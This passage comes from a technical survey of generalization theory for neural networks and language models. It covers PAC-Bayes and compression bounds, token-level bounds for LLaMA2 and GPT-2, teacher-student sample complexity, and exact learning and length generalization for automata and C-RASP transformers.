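*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend this idea from a single rule to a distribution Q over rules, which the learner may choose after seeing the data. In one common form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

(average of error_D(h)) ≤ (average training error) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

Both averages are over rules h drawn from Q. P is again a prior that does not depend on the data. KL(Q‖P), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one rule h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the result is nearly the Occam bound.

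Spreading Q over many rules reduces the penalty. Suppose the prior treats all 2^32 values of a weight as equally likely, and the network works about equally well for any value in one quarter of them. Specifying one value exactly would add 32 bits to the description, but a Q uniform over that quarter adds only 2 bits (ln 4 nats).

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, searched for a Q that made a PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. To their knowledge, the resulting bounds were the first non-vacuous numerical bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. Their networks had millions of weights, at least ten times the number of training examples. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity were vacuous for the networks that ordinary training produced. However, the PAC-Bayes guarantee covered a *stochastic*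 network, which draws its weights at random from Q, and not the fixed-weight network that engineers would normally use.

In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and co-authors applied the description-length idea to image networks. They started from random weights and let training change them only through a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix spread over all the weights. Anyone with the random seed can reconstruct the starting weights and the matrix, so the network's file needs only the short list. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes such compression bounds as the tightest available for modern image networks and large datasets. The bounds required changing how the networks were trained, so they do not apply to a network trained in the ordinary way.

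### Language models, one document at a time

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a loss with a limited range, but this loss grows without limit as the probability the model gives the correct token approaches zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's prediction with a small share α of uniform guessing. With α = 0.1, no token can have a loss above about 18.9 bits. The penalty in the Occam bound is then multiplied by the range of the loss.

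The proof also requires independent examples, but consecutive tokens depend on each other, so they treated each document as one example and averaged the loss over its tokens. This makes m the number of documents, which is far smaller than the number of tokens, so the file has to be very short. To shorten it, they developed SubLoRA, which combines the short list of numbers from the image work with LoRA, a technique that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two narrow matrices.

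Their results for GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, were as follows, in bits per token:

| Training method | Bound | Measured loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA alone | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Short list alone | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

A loss of 12.12 bits corresponds to choosing among about 4,450 equally likely tokens. The ordinarily trained model's measured loss corresponds to choosing among about 20, but its bound is vacuous. The models with a guarantee are therefore much worse than the model without one. The SubLoRA model often produces ungrammatical text, and the bound on how often its most probable token is wrong was 96.41 percent.

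Lotfi and colleagues also found slightly better bounds for larger models, such as 12.01 bits for one with 849 million weights, and concluded that larger models find more compressible solutions. The improvement does not extend to the bound on how often the most probable token is wrong, which was 96.51 percent for the largest model.

### Treating each token as an example

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead of documents. At each position in the training text, they compare the model's loss on the token that came next with its average loss over all the tokens that could have come next after the same preceding text. For a model chosen without looking at the text, the difference is zero on average, whatever came before. The running total of these differences is then a *martingale*,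 like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, where the stakes may depend on earlier rounds but the expected gain in each round is zero. Azuma's inequality shows that if each difference has a limited range, their average is about as unlikely to be far from zero as it would be if the differences were independent.

The rest of the proof is the same as for the Occam bound, with m now the number of tokens. A prior covers the fact that training chose the model after seeing the text. The result is a bound on

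the average, over all positions in the training text, of the expected loss when only the next token is drawn again.

The preceding text, or *context*, stays as it was in training. If the training text contains "The weather today is sunny", for example, the bound accounts for how well the model would have predicted "rainy" or "cold" after the same four words. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the bound does not cover contexts absent from the training text. In this respect, the token-level guarantee is weaker than an ordinary PAC guarantee, which covers whole new documents from the training distribution.

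The advantage is that the model needs much less compression. *Quantization*, which rounds each weight to one of a few values after training, is enough:

| Model, quantized after training | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on error of most probable token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 74.82% |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights | 10.47 | 89.50% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.50% |
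| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.26% |

For LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, the researchers used 2 bits per weight and a text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Uniform guessing would have a loss of 14.97 bits for these models. Unlike the SubLoRA models, the quantized GPT-2 small produces good text. The bounds apply to the quantized models with some uniform guessing mixed in, not to the full-precision originals.

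The larger LLaMA2 model has the worse bound because its file is ten times as long. At two bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight model takes 14 billion bits, which adds a penalty of about 6.4 percentage points to its error bound. The penalty for the 70-billion-weight model is about 20 points. Subtracting these penalties from the bounds leaves training errors of roughly 41 and 38 percent, so the larger model predicts better, but not by enough to offset its larger penalty.

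The bound holds simultaneously for every model in the class, regardless of how the model was found, so it is valid for LLaMA2 even though nobody outside Meta knows exactly which texts it was trained on. Testing the model directly on text it had certainly never seen would give a much tighter estimate.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that good performance on redrawn tokens requires real generalization, since many tokens can plausibly follow most contexts. For GPT-2 models of several sizes, they estimated the quantity that their bound limits and found correlations of 97.9 and 99.1 percent with two measures of performance on other tasks. However, any quantity that steadily improves with model size would correlate strongly with performance across models like these.

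In another experiment, they trained versions of GPT-2 small with context limited to the last few tokens. The bound was 11.1 bits with one token of context, 9.0 with two, 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024. Extending the context from four tokens to 1,024 improved the bound by only 0.3 bits, which suggests that little of the guarantee depends on long contexts.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, reduced the penalty by taking into account how much the loss varies. If it varies little from token to token, the average is more reliable than its worst-case range suggests. Let c be 0.693 times the number of bits in the quantized model, divided by the number of training tokens. (A small term for δ hardly matters.) The main part of the penalty in the 2024 bound is proportional to √c, whereas the new penalty is

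c · ln V + Σ · √c + √(2c) + (quantization gap).

V is the vocabulary size, Σ measures the variation in the loss, and the quantization gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights. The term √(2c) comes from mixing in uniform guessing.

Their illustration uses typical values rather than results from a particular model. It assumes 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. The four terms then add up to about 2.6 bits per token. Adding the measured loss of about 2.9 bits gives a bound of about 5.5 bits, well below the 15.6 bits for guessing.

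They also evaluated the bound for Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not quantize properly. With 4 bits per weight, the bound improved as the models grew because Σ and the quantization gap fell. The other two terms, which make up most of the penalty, depend only on c and V, so they stay the same when the bits per weight and the ratio of tokens to weights are fixed.

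Finzi and colleagues also argue that c should eventually fall. The information a model has absorbed is at most the total amount by which its loss during training exceeded its final loss. In the Pythia models, this total grew only about as fast as the square root of the number of weights. For models of Pythia's size, this measure gives worse bounds than counting the bits in the quantized weights, but they estimate that it would start to give better bounds at 20 to 30 billion weights. They acknowledge that the bound still concerns single tokens in training contexts, and that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more.

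### Sampling weights until they fit

The bounds so far apply to a particular trained network once someone has compressed it. Other theorems estimate in advance how many examples are enough, assuming that a small network could do the task. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) analyse a learner called *Guess and Check*, which draws all the weights of a network at random, checks whether the network gets every training example right, and repeats until one does.

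This learner favours simple rules even though it treats all settings of the weights alike. Suppose a setting is a string of 1,000 bits, and the computer runs it as a program, ignoring everything after the first end marker. A rule that a 20-bit program can express, counting the marker, accounts for at least 2^(−20) of all settings, because the other 980 bits can be anything. A rule that only one full-length string can express accounts for 2^(−1000) of them.

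Neural networks have similar redundancy. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, and a smaller network with only 5 hidden units computes the true rule. Buzaglo and colleagues call the smaller network the *teacher* and the larger one the *student*. The student computes the same rule if five of its hidden units have the same weights as the teacher's and the other 995 have an outgoing weight of zero. The 99,500 weights going into those 995 units can then take any values, so only 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights have to be right. If each weight has 16 possible values, a random draw gets all 1,500 right with probability 16^(−1500).

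Let p be the probability that a random draw computes the true rule on inputs from D. The learner needs at most about 1/p draws, on average, before it finds a network that fits. It is therefore in effect choosing from about 1/p rules drawn before it saw the data, and the finite-class bound applies to them. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem states that, for δ below 1/5 and p below 1/2,

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))

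examples are enough for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For the network above and ε = δ = 0.01:

| Bound | Weights it counts | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Finite class of all students | 101,000 | 28.0 million |
| Guess and Check | 1,500 | 417,000 |
| Finite class of all teachers | 505 | 140,000 |

So the student needs about three times as many examples as someone who knew the teacher's size in advance, instead of 200 times as many.

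*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to transformers. The teachers are transformers that carry out programs in C-RASP, a small language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. One such program uses seven operations to check whether parentheses are balanced. If a transformer of constant width can carry out the program with weights from a finite set, the number of examples that suffices for a student grows in proportion to the student's width, rather than to its square as in the finite-class bound. Henry and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers with several attention heads, in which the main term is the student's width times the teacher's. For a student of width 1,024 and a teacher of width 16, this product is 1/64 of the square of the student's width.

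Both theorems assume that a small teacher exists. Someone can write down the program for balanced parentheses, but nobody knows how small a teacher for photographs could be, since no network has reached zero test error even on handwritten digits. ResNet50, a standard image network, has an error of about 25 percent on ImageNet. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match this error only if a network with one-twentieth of the channels in each layer, and about 159,000 parameters in total, could classify the photographs perfectly. They note that training might fail to find such a network even if it exists.

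The theorems also assume that the learned network fits the training data perfectly. For a teacher that makes some errors, Buzaglo and colleagues have a version that allows training errors, but the number of examples then grows with 1/ε², as in agnostic learning. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets (2024)* analyses random networks that fit noisy labels perfectly and finds "tempered overfitting", meaning that memorizing the noise worsens their predictions without making them useless.

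### Is gradient descent like random sampling?

Guess and Check could take up to 2^6,000 draws in the example above, so engineers train networks with gradient descent instead. It starts from one random setting of the weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the training loss. The teacher–student theorems apply to real training only if gradient descent finds networks that generalize about as well as the ones Guess and Check finds.

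Some experiments support this. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that randomly sampled networks generalized as well as networks trained by gradient descent. But Buzaglo and colleagues note that such experiments can't be run with more than a few dozen training examples. Other researchers compared the two methods on larger problems by approximating random networks mathematically, usually assuming the networks are infinitely wide. Henry and colleagues report that their own experiments match the prediction that the student's size has only a mild effect. That match supports random sampling as a model of training only indirectly, since other learners biased toward simple rules could show the same pattern.

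Buzaglo and colleagues also prove that almost all settings that fit enough data have low error. In the example with 1,500 constrained weights and a million training examples, the share of fitting settings with an error above 1 percent is below 10^(−400), except with similarly small probability. A training method that often produced poor networks would have to favour this tiny share.

Gradient descent could end up at one of the very rare settings that fit the training examples but predict badly, because it does not choose settings in proportion to their number. If one-way functions exist, this must happen whenever it fits examples of Pérez-Guijarro's functions with secret keys, before he alters them to reveal the key. These functions have a small teacher, so Guess and Check generalizes well from a moderate number of examples. But no efficient learner can predict them, so gradient descent predicts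 badly even when it fits the examples.

So we cannot use random sampling as a model of gradient descent on every task with a small teacher. Secret keys are an extreme case, though, and the small experiments are some evidence that the two methods behave similarly on ordinary tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when practical training methods favour the bad settings.

### The same bound for a rule that changes at length 21

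All these bounds still apply only to the distribution or text that the training data came from. Suppose a learner trains on 1.28 million random strings of at most 20 symbols and returns a rule, stored in a 100,000-bit file, that computes parity at every length. Adding a switch that reverses the rule's answers on strings longer than 20 symbols might lengthen the file by 1,000 bits. Both rules have a training error of 0, and the Occam penalty rises only from 16.46 to 16.54 percentage points. The bound barely changes, although the modified rule is wrong on every longer string.

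The same is true of the token-level bounds. If no training context has more than 1,024 tokens, changing a model to produce nonsense on longer contexts would not affect its expected loss on the training contexts, and the change would add very little to a model file of several billion bits.

In the teacher–student theorems, the training distribution D enters through the definition of p. Buzaglo and colleagues count a network as equivalent to the teacher if the two agree with probability 1 on inputs from D. If D produces only strings of up to 20 symbols, the parity rule and its switched version are equivalent, so a draw of either one counts as success. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues assume that the training sequences have at most T symbols and measure the error on sequences from the same distribution. T does not appear in their formula for the number of examples, so the same number suffices for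 any maximum length, but only if training and test inputs share that maximum.

Guess and Check may still tend to return networks that follow the right rule on longer strings. If the switch requires ten more weights to have particular values, with 16 possible values each, then copies of the switched network are about a trillion times rarer than copies of the plain one. But a student may be able to compute either rule in many other ways, and the switch can come at any length above 20. A guarantee would require a proof that all the rules that match the true one on short strings but differ on longer ones together account for only a small share of the settings that fit.

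## Learning a rule exactly from all short inputs

The guarantees so far allow a small error, measured on some distribution. *Exact learning* requires a rule that agrees with the true one on every input. One branch of the theory uses no distribution. The learner receives the correct label of every string up to some length N, and it succeeds only if it returns a rule that is correct on strings of every length. For example, the data could be a complete table of binary strings of up to 20 symbols with their labels. Parity and the parity rule with a switch at length 21 both fit that table, so success depends on which of them the learner chooses.

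### Identification in the limit

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that a learner eventually succeeds if it goes through a list of all the rules in its class and returns the first one that fits the table. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) adapts his proof to tables of growing length. The class may be infinite, but a computer must be able to list its rules, and each rule must answer every string in finitely many steps.

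Suppose the true rule first appears as entry 1,000 on the list. Each of the 999 earlier entries then disagrees with it on at least one string. Pick one such string for each earlier entry, and let N be the length of the longest. A table up to length N eliminates all 999, so the learner returns the true rule, and it returns the same rule for every longer table.

Gold called this *identification in the limit*. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient N exists for each true rule, but it does not give the value of N, because that depends on the true rule's position on the list, which the learner does not know. If parity comes before its switched version, the learner returns parity at N = 20 whichever of the two is true, so it cannot tell from the table whether its current answer is final.

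A more cautious learner could answer "pass" until it is certain. Chen and colleagues point out that such a learner exists only if every rule in the class has some table that no other rule in the class fits. Some very simple classes don't meet this condition, such as the class of rules that answer yes on only finitely many strings. For any N, the rule that always answers no fits the same table as a rule that answers yes only on a single string longer than N.

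### Length complexity

To get a value for N, Chen and colleagues make it depend on how complicated the true rule is. They give each description of a rule a complexity, such as its length in bits, so that only finitely many descriptions have complexity c or less. The *length complexity* of these rules is

N(c) is the smallest n such that any two different rules of complexity at most c disagree on some string of at most n symbols.

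No learner can always succeed with a shorter table. If the table stops before N(c), two of the rules agree on every entry, so whatever the learner returns is wrong for at least one of them.

A learner that returns the simplest rule that fits needs no more than N(c). Its rule is at most as complicated as the true one, so both have complexity at most c. If the two rules were different, they would disagree somewhere in the table, but both fit the table, so they are the same rule. This proof depends on the learner's preference for simplicity, whereas the PAC proof holds however the learner chooses among the rules that fit.

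The learner does not need to be given c, but engineers need an upper limit on c to tell whether the learner's answer is final. They cannot get that limit from the table.

The simplest-rule learner is optimal only in the worst case over all rules of complexity up to c. For example, a learner that always returns parity needs no examples when parity is the true rule, but it fails for every other rule.

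### Finite automata and parity

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. Some states are accepting, and the automaton outputs yes if it finishes in one of them. Parity needs two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. Chen and colleagues prove that N(c) is at most 2c − 2 when complexity is measured by the number of states.

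Their proof sorts the states of an automaton into finer and finer groups. The same method can sort the combined states of two automata, one with m states and the other with n. At stage i, two states belong to the same group if every string of at most i symbols is either accepted from both or rejected from both. Stage 0 has two groups, the accepting states and the others, unless all the states are accepting or none are, in which case the two automata accept the same strings. Later stages can only split these groups.

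Once a stage splits nothing, no later stage splits anything. Suppose stage i + 1 splits nothing, but some string of i + 2 symbols separates two states. Its first symbol leads from them to two further states, which the remaining i + 1 symbols separate. Since stage i + 1 split nothing, some string of at most i symbols also separates these two further states. Adding the first symbol to the front of that string gives a string of at most i + 1 symbols that separates the original pair, so the original two states were already in different groups.

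Each stage therefore adds at least one group until the splitting ends. There are only m + n states, so it ends by stage m + n − 2. If the two automata disagree on any string, they disagree on one with at most m + n − 2 symbols. When neither has more than c states, this length is at most 2c − 2.

For parity, m is 2, so an automaton with n states that differs from parity must do so on some string of at most n symbols. An automaton that matches parity on the complete table up to length 20 but differs later therefore needs at least 21 states. One automaton with exactly 21 states counts 1s up to 20, stays at 20 after that, and answers yes when its count is odd. It first goes wrong on a string of twenty-one 1s. The rule that reverses parity on all strings longer than 20 symbols takes 43 states.

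A learner that returns the smallest automaton that fits chooses parity over either of these. It already finds parity at N = 2, from the labels of seven strings (the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11). But if the 43-state rule is the true one, the learner still returns parity when given the table up to length 20, and it is wrong on every longer string. The bound for 43 states is 84 symbols, and a table of all strings up to that length has about 4 × 10^25 entries.

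If the engineers know that some automaton with at most 11 states computes the true rule, then the smallest automaton that fits the table up to length 20 is right at every length, because 2c − 2 is 20 when c is 11. This guarantee depends on the assumption about the true rule, just as a PAC guarantee depends on the assumption of a single distribution.

### Classes with no computable bound

For automata, a simple formula gives the sufficient length. In general, Chen and colleagues prove that a program can compute a sufficient length from c exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions define the same *language*, which is the set of strings on which a rule answers yes.

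Suppose first that a program computes a sufficient length. We can then compare two descriptions of complexity at most c by computing this length and running both rules on every string up to that length. If the rules agree on all of these strings, they agree everywhere.

Suppose instead that an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent. Then we can compute N(c) by listing every pair of descriptions of complexity at most c and discarding the equivalent pairs. For each remaining pair, we try strings in order of length until the two rules disagree. Each search ends because the two rules differ on some string, and N(c) is the length of the longest string found.

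*Context-free grammars* have no such equivalence test. A context-free grammar is a list of replacement rules that linguists and programmers use to describe nested structure. For example, "replace S with 0S1 or with nothing" produces 01, 0011, 000111 and so on. A computer can efficiently check whether a grammar produces a given string, but no algorithm can decide, for every two grammars, whether they produce the same strings. This is true even if each replacement contains at most one symbol that can itself be replaced.

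So no program can compute a sufficient length from a grammar's size. Gold's theorem still applies, and the simplest-rule learner will eventually find the right grammar. But for every computable function of c, N(c) is larger at some sizes, so no general method can decide when the table is long enough.

### Counting programs

For transformers, the theory uses C-RASP, the small language of programs that count symbols and compare the counts. Yang and colleagues give a C-RASP program that recognizes balanced brackets nested at most four deep. In words:

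1. At each position, let the level be the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets so far.
2. Call a position good if its level is between 0 and 4.
3. Answer yes if every position is good and the last level is 0.

For the string `())(`, the levels are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The last level is right, but the third position is not good, so the answer is no. The *depth* of a program is the number of counts nested inside one another. This program has depth 2, because it checks that every position is good by counting the positions where a comparison of earlier counts failed. Each unit of depth corresponds to one layer of a transformer.

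Chen and colleagues prove bounds for two restricted kinds of C-RASP program on binary strings. Their one-layer programs answer yes to a string of n symbols if

a · (number of 1s) > b · n + d,

where a, b and d are whole numbers of size at most T, and a is positive. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, the program checks whether most symbols are 1s. A table up to a length proportional to T² is enough to identify the true program.

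A short calculation for the main case shows where the square comes from. Each program has a cut-off for the number of 1s, (bn + d)/a. Suppose a second program has constants a′, b′ and d′, and that b/a and b′/a′ are different fractions between 0 and 1. These fractions differ by at least 1/(aa′), so the gap between the two cut-offs eventually grows with n. The constants d and d′ can delay this, but the gap exceeds 1 once n is above 3T². Some whole number then lies between the cut-offs, and the programs disagree on any string of length n with that many 1s. For T = 100, strings of 30,001 symbols are long enough to tell the two programs apart.

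In the two-layer programs, the first layer makes K comparisons at each position, each checking whether the share of 1s so far exceeds a fixed fraction. The second layer counts the positions where each comparison held, combines the counts with whole-number weights, and compares the total with a multiple of the length. For instance, such a program can check whether 1s were in the majority at more than half of all positions. For these programs, a length of T raised to a power proportional to K is sufficient. Chen and colleagues have no matching lower bound, but they guess that the required length grows like T^K when K is small compared with T.

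The proof treats a string as a path on a graph and records the share of positions where the path lies above each of the K lines. The achievable combinations of shares form a finite number of regions with flat sides. If two programs differ, they disagree throughout some part of one of these regions. The equations of that part's sides have small whole-number coefficients, so it cannot be arbitrarily thin, and some string of moderate length has shares that fall inside it.

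### Hilbert's tenth problem and two-layer transformers

Chen and colleagues left open what happens without their restrictions. Yang and colleagues proved that for C-RASP in general no program can compute a sufficient length, even at depth 2. Their proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which Yuri Matiyasevich settled by showing that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

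Any polynomial equation breaks up into small equations of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. Yang and colleagues represent the value of a variable by the number of times its letter occurs in a string. A program can then check x + y = z directly by comparing counts. Multiplication is harder, since C-RASP can add counts but not multiply them. Their solution is to use strings like this one, which represents 2 · 3 = 6:

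xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

The spaces are only for legibility. There are two x's and three y's, and each of the three blocks has one z for each x, giving six z's in total. The capital letters let the program check this by counting alone. At every y, the z's so far must outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's so far must be equal. A few more comparisons ensure that the letters are in the right order.

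A larger program checks a whole system of equations. It reads the strings for the equations one after another, with a divider between them, and checks that each variable has the same count wherever it appears. This program outputs yes on at least one string exactly when the original equation has a solution. So no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program ever outputs yes. An equivalence test could decide this by comparing the program with one that always outputs no, so there is no equivalence test either. By Chen and colleagues' theorem, there is therefore no computable bound on the length.

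The result also holds for idealized transformers that round their internal numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside *attention*, the operation by which each position takes a weighted average over earlier positions. These transformers compute the same rules as C-RASP programs. No learner for them can always stop after finitely many examples with the right answer, even if it is given a limit on the size of the true rule.

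This theorem is about the worst rules in the class. The programs used to prove it encode arbitrary polynomial equations, but a program that matches brackets may be easy to identify from short strings. Yang and colleagues offer their results as one reason why transformers in experiments eventually fail on long enough inputs. That explanation is plausible for complicated rules, but for a task with a very short program, one would also have to show that another program of similar size agrees with it on all the training lengths and differs on longer inputs.

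### Why the two-layer results are consistent

The computable bound for two layers and the proof that no computable bound exists apply to different sets of programs. Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs cannot use fixed offsets, so they can test whether more than half of the symbols so far are 1s, but not whether the 1s outnumber the 0s by at most four. The construction for multiplication needs tests with fixed offsets, for example to check that there is exactly one more y than Y.

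Yang and colleagues also prove that the restricted programs cannot recognize balanced brackets with a fixed limit on nesting. On a graph of opening brackets against closing brackets, a string with limited nesting stays within a narrow band along the diagonal. Without offsets, every comparison in the first layer is a straight line through the origin. Far from the origin, these lines all lie outside the band, except possibly the diagonal, which only separates level zero from higher levels. Suppose two long strings differ only near the end, where one briefly reaches level five and the other stops at four. If both return to level zero at the same positions, the program gives them the same answer.

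Chen and colleagues measure a constant by its size, T, while Yang and colleagues measure it by the number of bits needed to write it down. A 30-bit constant can be as large as a billion, so a length that grows with T² grows exponentially with the number of bits.

Yang and colleagues discuss another apparent conflict, this one with a bound that Izzo, Nichani and Lee proved in 2026 for certain two-layer transformers. In those transformers, a small change in the input to the functions that act on each position causes only a small change in their output. All the translations of C-RASP into transformers that Yang and colleagues know of violate this condition, for instance by rounding.

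### Transformers with fixed precision

Computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so real transformers round inside attention too. If attention spreads evenly over too many positions, each weight rounds to zero. With 10 bits after the binary point, at most 1,024 positions can have a nonzero weight. Such a transformer can count up to some threshold, but it cannot compare two counts that grow without limit, so it cannot do the multiplication check.

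For these transformers, with any number of layers, Yang and colleagues prove that a computable length is sufficient and that it grows exponentially with the precision, width and number of layers. They translate each transformer into a formula about earlier positions. For example, "at least three a's" becomes "there is an a, with another a before it, and another before that". A formula for at least n a's needs about n such steps, but writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so the translation can make the description exponentially longer. If any string satisfies such a formula, then so does a string whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the formula. Applying this result to the formula "these two rules disagree" gives the bound.

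In the worst case, the exponential growth is unavoidable. For example, a program that reads strings of a's might answer yes only when the string has exactly 2^30 symbols. The constant takes 31 bits to write down, but the only string the program accepts is more than a billion symbols long. Until the table includes that string, no learner can distinguish this program from one that always answers no.

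### Gradient training, sampled data and noise

None of these theorems describes how engineers train a network. Chen and colleagues study the simplest-rule learner to avoid analysing gradient descent, whose dynamics are hard to work out even for two layers. They acknowledge that finding the simplest rule is computationally intractable in general. Yang and colleagues regard the setting as a best case because the learner sees every string up to length N and fits them all perfectly. They infer that gradient descent on limited data must face a harder problem. That inference holds for a guarantee that covers every rule in the class, but on a single task, gradient descent may need less than the worst case if its inductive bias happens to favour the true rule.

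A complete table also quickly becomes too large to collect as the maximum length grows. It has 2.2 trillion strings at a maximum length of 40 and about 2.5 × 10^30 at 100. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a much smaller sample of long strings would be enough for fixed-precision transformers.

Every label must also be correct. If one is wrong, the true rule does not fit any table that contains that label, so the simplest-rule learner cannot return the true rule, however large N becomes.

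Learning also counts as successful only if the learned rule is correct on inputs of every length. Engineers who train a model on five-digit sums and need ten-digit ones would be content with a rule that fails at a million digits. Chen and colleagues leave open how to define this kind of partial length generalization.

### Does general intelligence require exact learning?

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that exact learning should be the goal for AI systems that reason, whether or not the data form a complete table. Their argument has five premises:

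1. A generally intelligent system must reason deductively, and deduction leaves no room for error.
2. For a well-specified reasoning problem, the rules determine which answers are correct, so being right on every such problem is a meaningful goal. (In image recognition, only the data define the task.)
3. The developers of a general-purpose system do not know which problems users will give it, so they have to prepare for every distribution of problems.
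4. Low error on the training distribution does not ensure low error on every distribution.
5. Hand-written rules cannot replace learning, because natural language is too variable.

They conclude that researchers should stop optimizing average performance on reasoning problems and aim for correctness on every one.

Preparing for every distribution does amount to exact learning, since a distribution can put all its probability on a single input.

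György and colleagues use the comparison of two numbers to show how far statistical learning can fall short of learning a rule exactly. Suppose all pairs of 32-bit numbers are equally likely, and the true rule is either "the left number is at least as large as the right one" or "the left number is larger". The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens once in 2^32 pairs. With fewer than 2^31 random examples, about 2.1 billion, every learner has at least a 1 in 4 chance of failing to identify one of the two rules. Both are linear rules on 64 bits, a class with VC dimension 65, so by Blumer and colleagues' theorem about 538,000 examples are enough for an error of at most 1 percent with 99 percent probability. Exact learning fails here even though the training distribution covers every possible input.

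A particular learner might still happen to favor the right rule. György and colleagues prove that a plain feed-forward network with standard gradient training does not, because swapping the two numbers and reversing every answer turns one rule into the other, and the training procedure treats the two versions alike. For a learner that returns the linear rule with the widest margin between yes and no examples, a well-chosen set of at most 130 examples is enough to find the right rule. But choosing that set requires already knowing the right rule, and György and colleagues expect the set to work poorly for a neural network.

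The premises about intelligence and unknown distributions are easier to dispute. People are considered generally intelligent even though they make mistakes in long calculations. Developers who do not know the exact distribution of future problems may still know enough to ignore most possible distributions. György and colleagues concede that practical use may not strictly require generalization to every new situation, but they argue that exactness would spare designers from deciding which failures are acceptable.

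They also consider the objection that current methods may remove the mistakes that matter without a change of goal. They answer that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic. The failures they list, such as errors in counting and simple word problems, come from models of mid-2025 or earlier, and they acknowledge that newer models often fix such problems. In their own experiment, a transformer trained on logic puzzles with written-out reasoning steps scored 100 percent on new puzzles from the same generator and 99.9 percent on puzzles from a different one. This falls short of exactness, but it is much better than training on answers alone achieved, so it also supports the objection.

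Nobody could confirm exactness by testing, either. Just comparing 32-bit numbers would mean checking about 1.8 × 10^19 pairs. György and colleagues suggest formal verification and a deliberate search for failures, and they consider exactness a useful goal even where nobody can verify it.

A system could also hand its problems to a symbolic solver, which makes no errors of logic. György and colleagues answer that a learned component would still have to translate ordinary language into symbols. They cite a translator that was right 76 percent of the time on familiar kinds of statement and 46 percent on others.

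Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out a general method for learning rules exactly from examples with two-layer transformers of a certain type. It concerns learners that must succeed on every rule in a class, so it does not apply to designers who want a system to add or compare numbers. They already know the rule and can choose examples, worked steps or an architecture that favour it.

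## Guarantees that combine sample size and input length

The exact-learning theorems cover every length but require a complete table of short strings, which quickly grows to trillions of entries. A random sample is enough for PAC bounds, but they apply only to the training lengths. Henry and colleagues combine the two approaches for fixed-precision transformers. They bound the error on strings of any length for a learner that has fitted a random sample of shorter strings.

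### Why short strings can settle the comparison

Yang and colleagues proved that some computable length is sufficient for fixed-precision transformers. Henry and colleagues derived such a length, C, from the dimensions of two networks, the teacher that computes the true rule and the student that training produces. Both networks give an output at every position of the string, and neither has positional encodings, the extra inputs that mark each symbol's position.

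Such a transformer can record that something occurred earlier in the string and, up to a fixed limit, how often, but it cannot erase that record. An automaton that tracks this information therefore never returns to a state it has left. We can build a third automaton of the same kind from the teacher and the student, which compares their outputs as it reads a string. It enters a disagreement state as soon as the outputs differ and stays there.

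Suppose the student answers yes once it has read an *a* at the start and a *b* somewhere later, while the teacher also requires another *a* after that *b*. If a string starts with *b*, both networks answer no whatever follows, so the result of the comparison is known after one symbol. If it starts with *a*, the result is not known until the first *b*, when the student switches to yes and the teacher still answers no.

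Suppose the comparison automaton can change state at most C times. If the student and the teacher disagree on some string, we can delete every symbol that left the state unchanged. In the example, *aaaab* shrinks to *ab*. The shortened string passes through the same states, so it still ends in disagreement, and it has at most C symbols. Therefore, if the student and the teacher agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on all strings.

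The argument suits rules about which symbols have occurred and in what order. It does not cover parity or column-by-column addition, because parity's automaton switches back and forth between two states and the carry in addition can go from 0 to 1 and back.

### From a sample to every longer length

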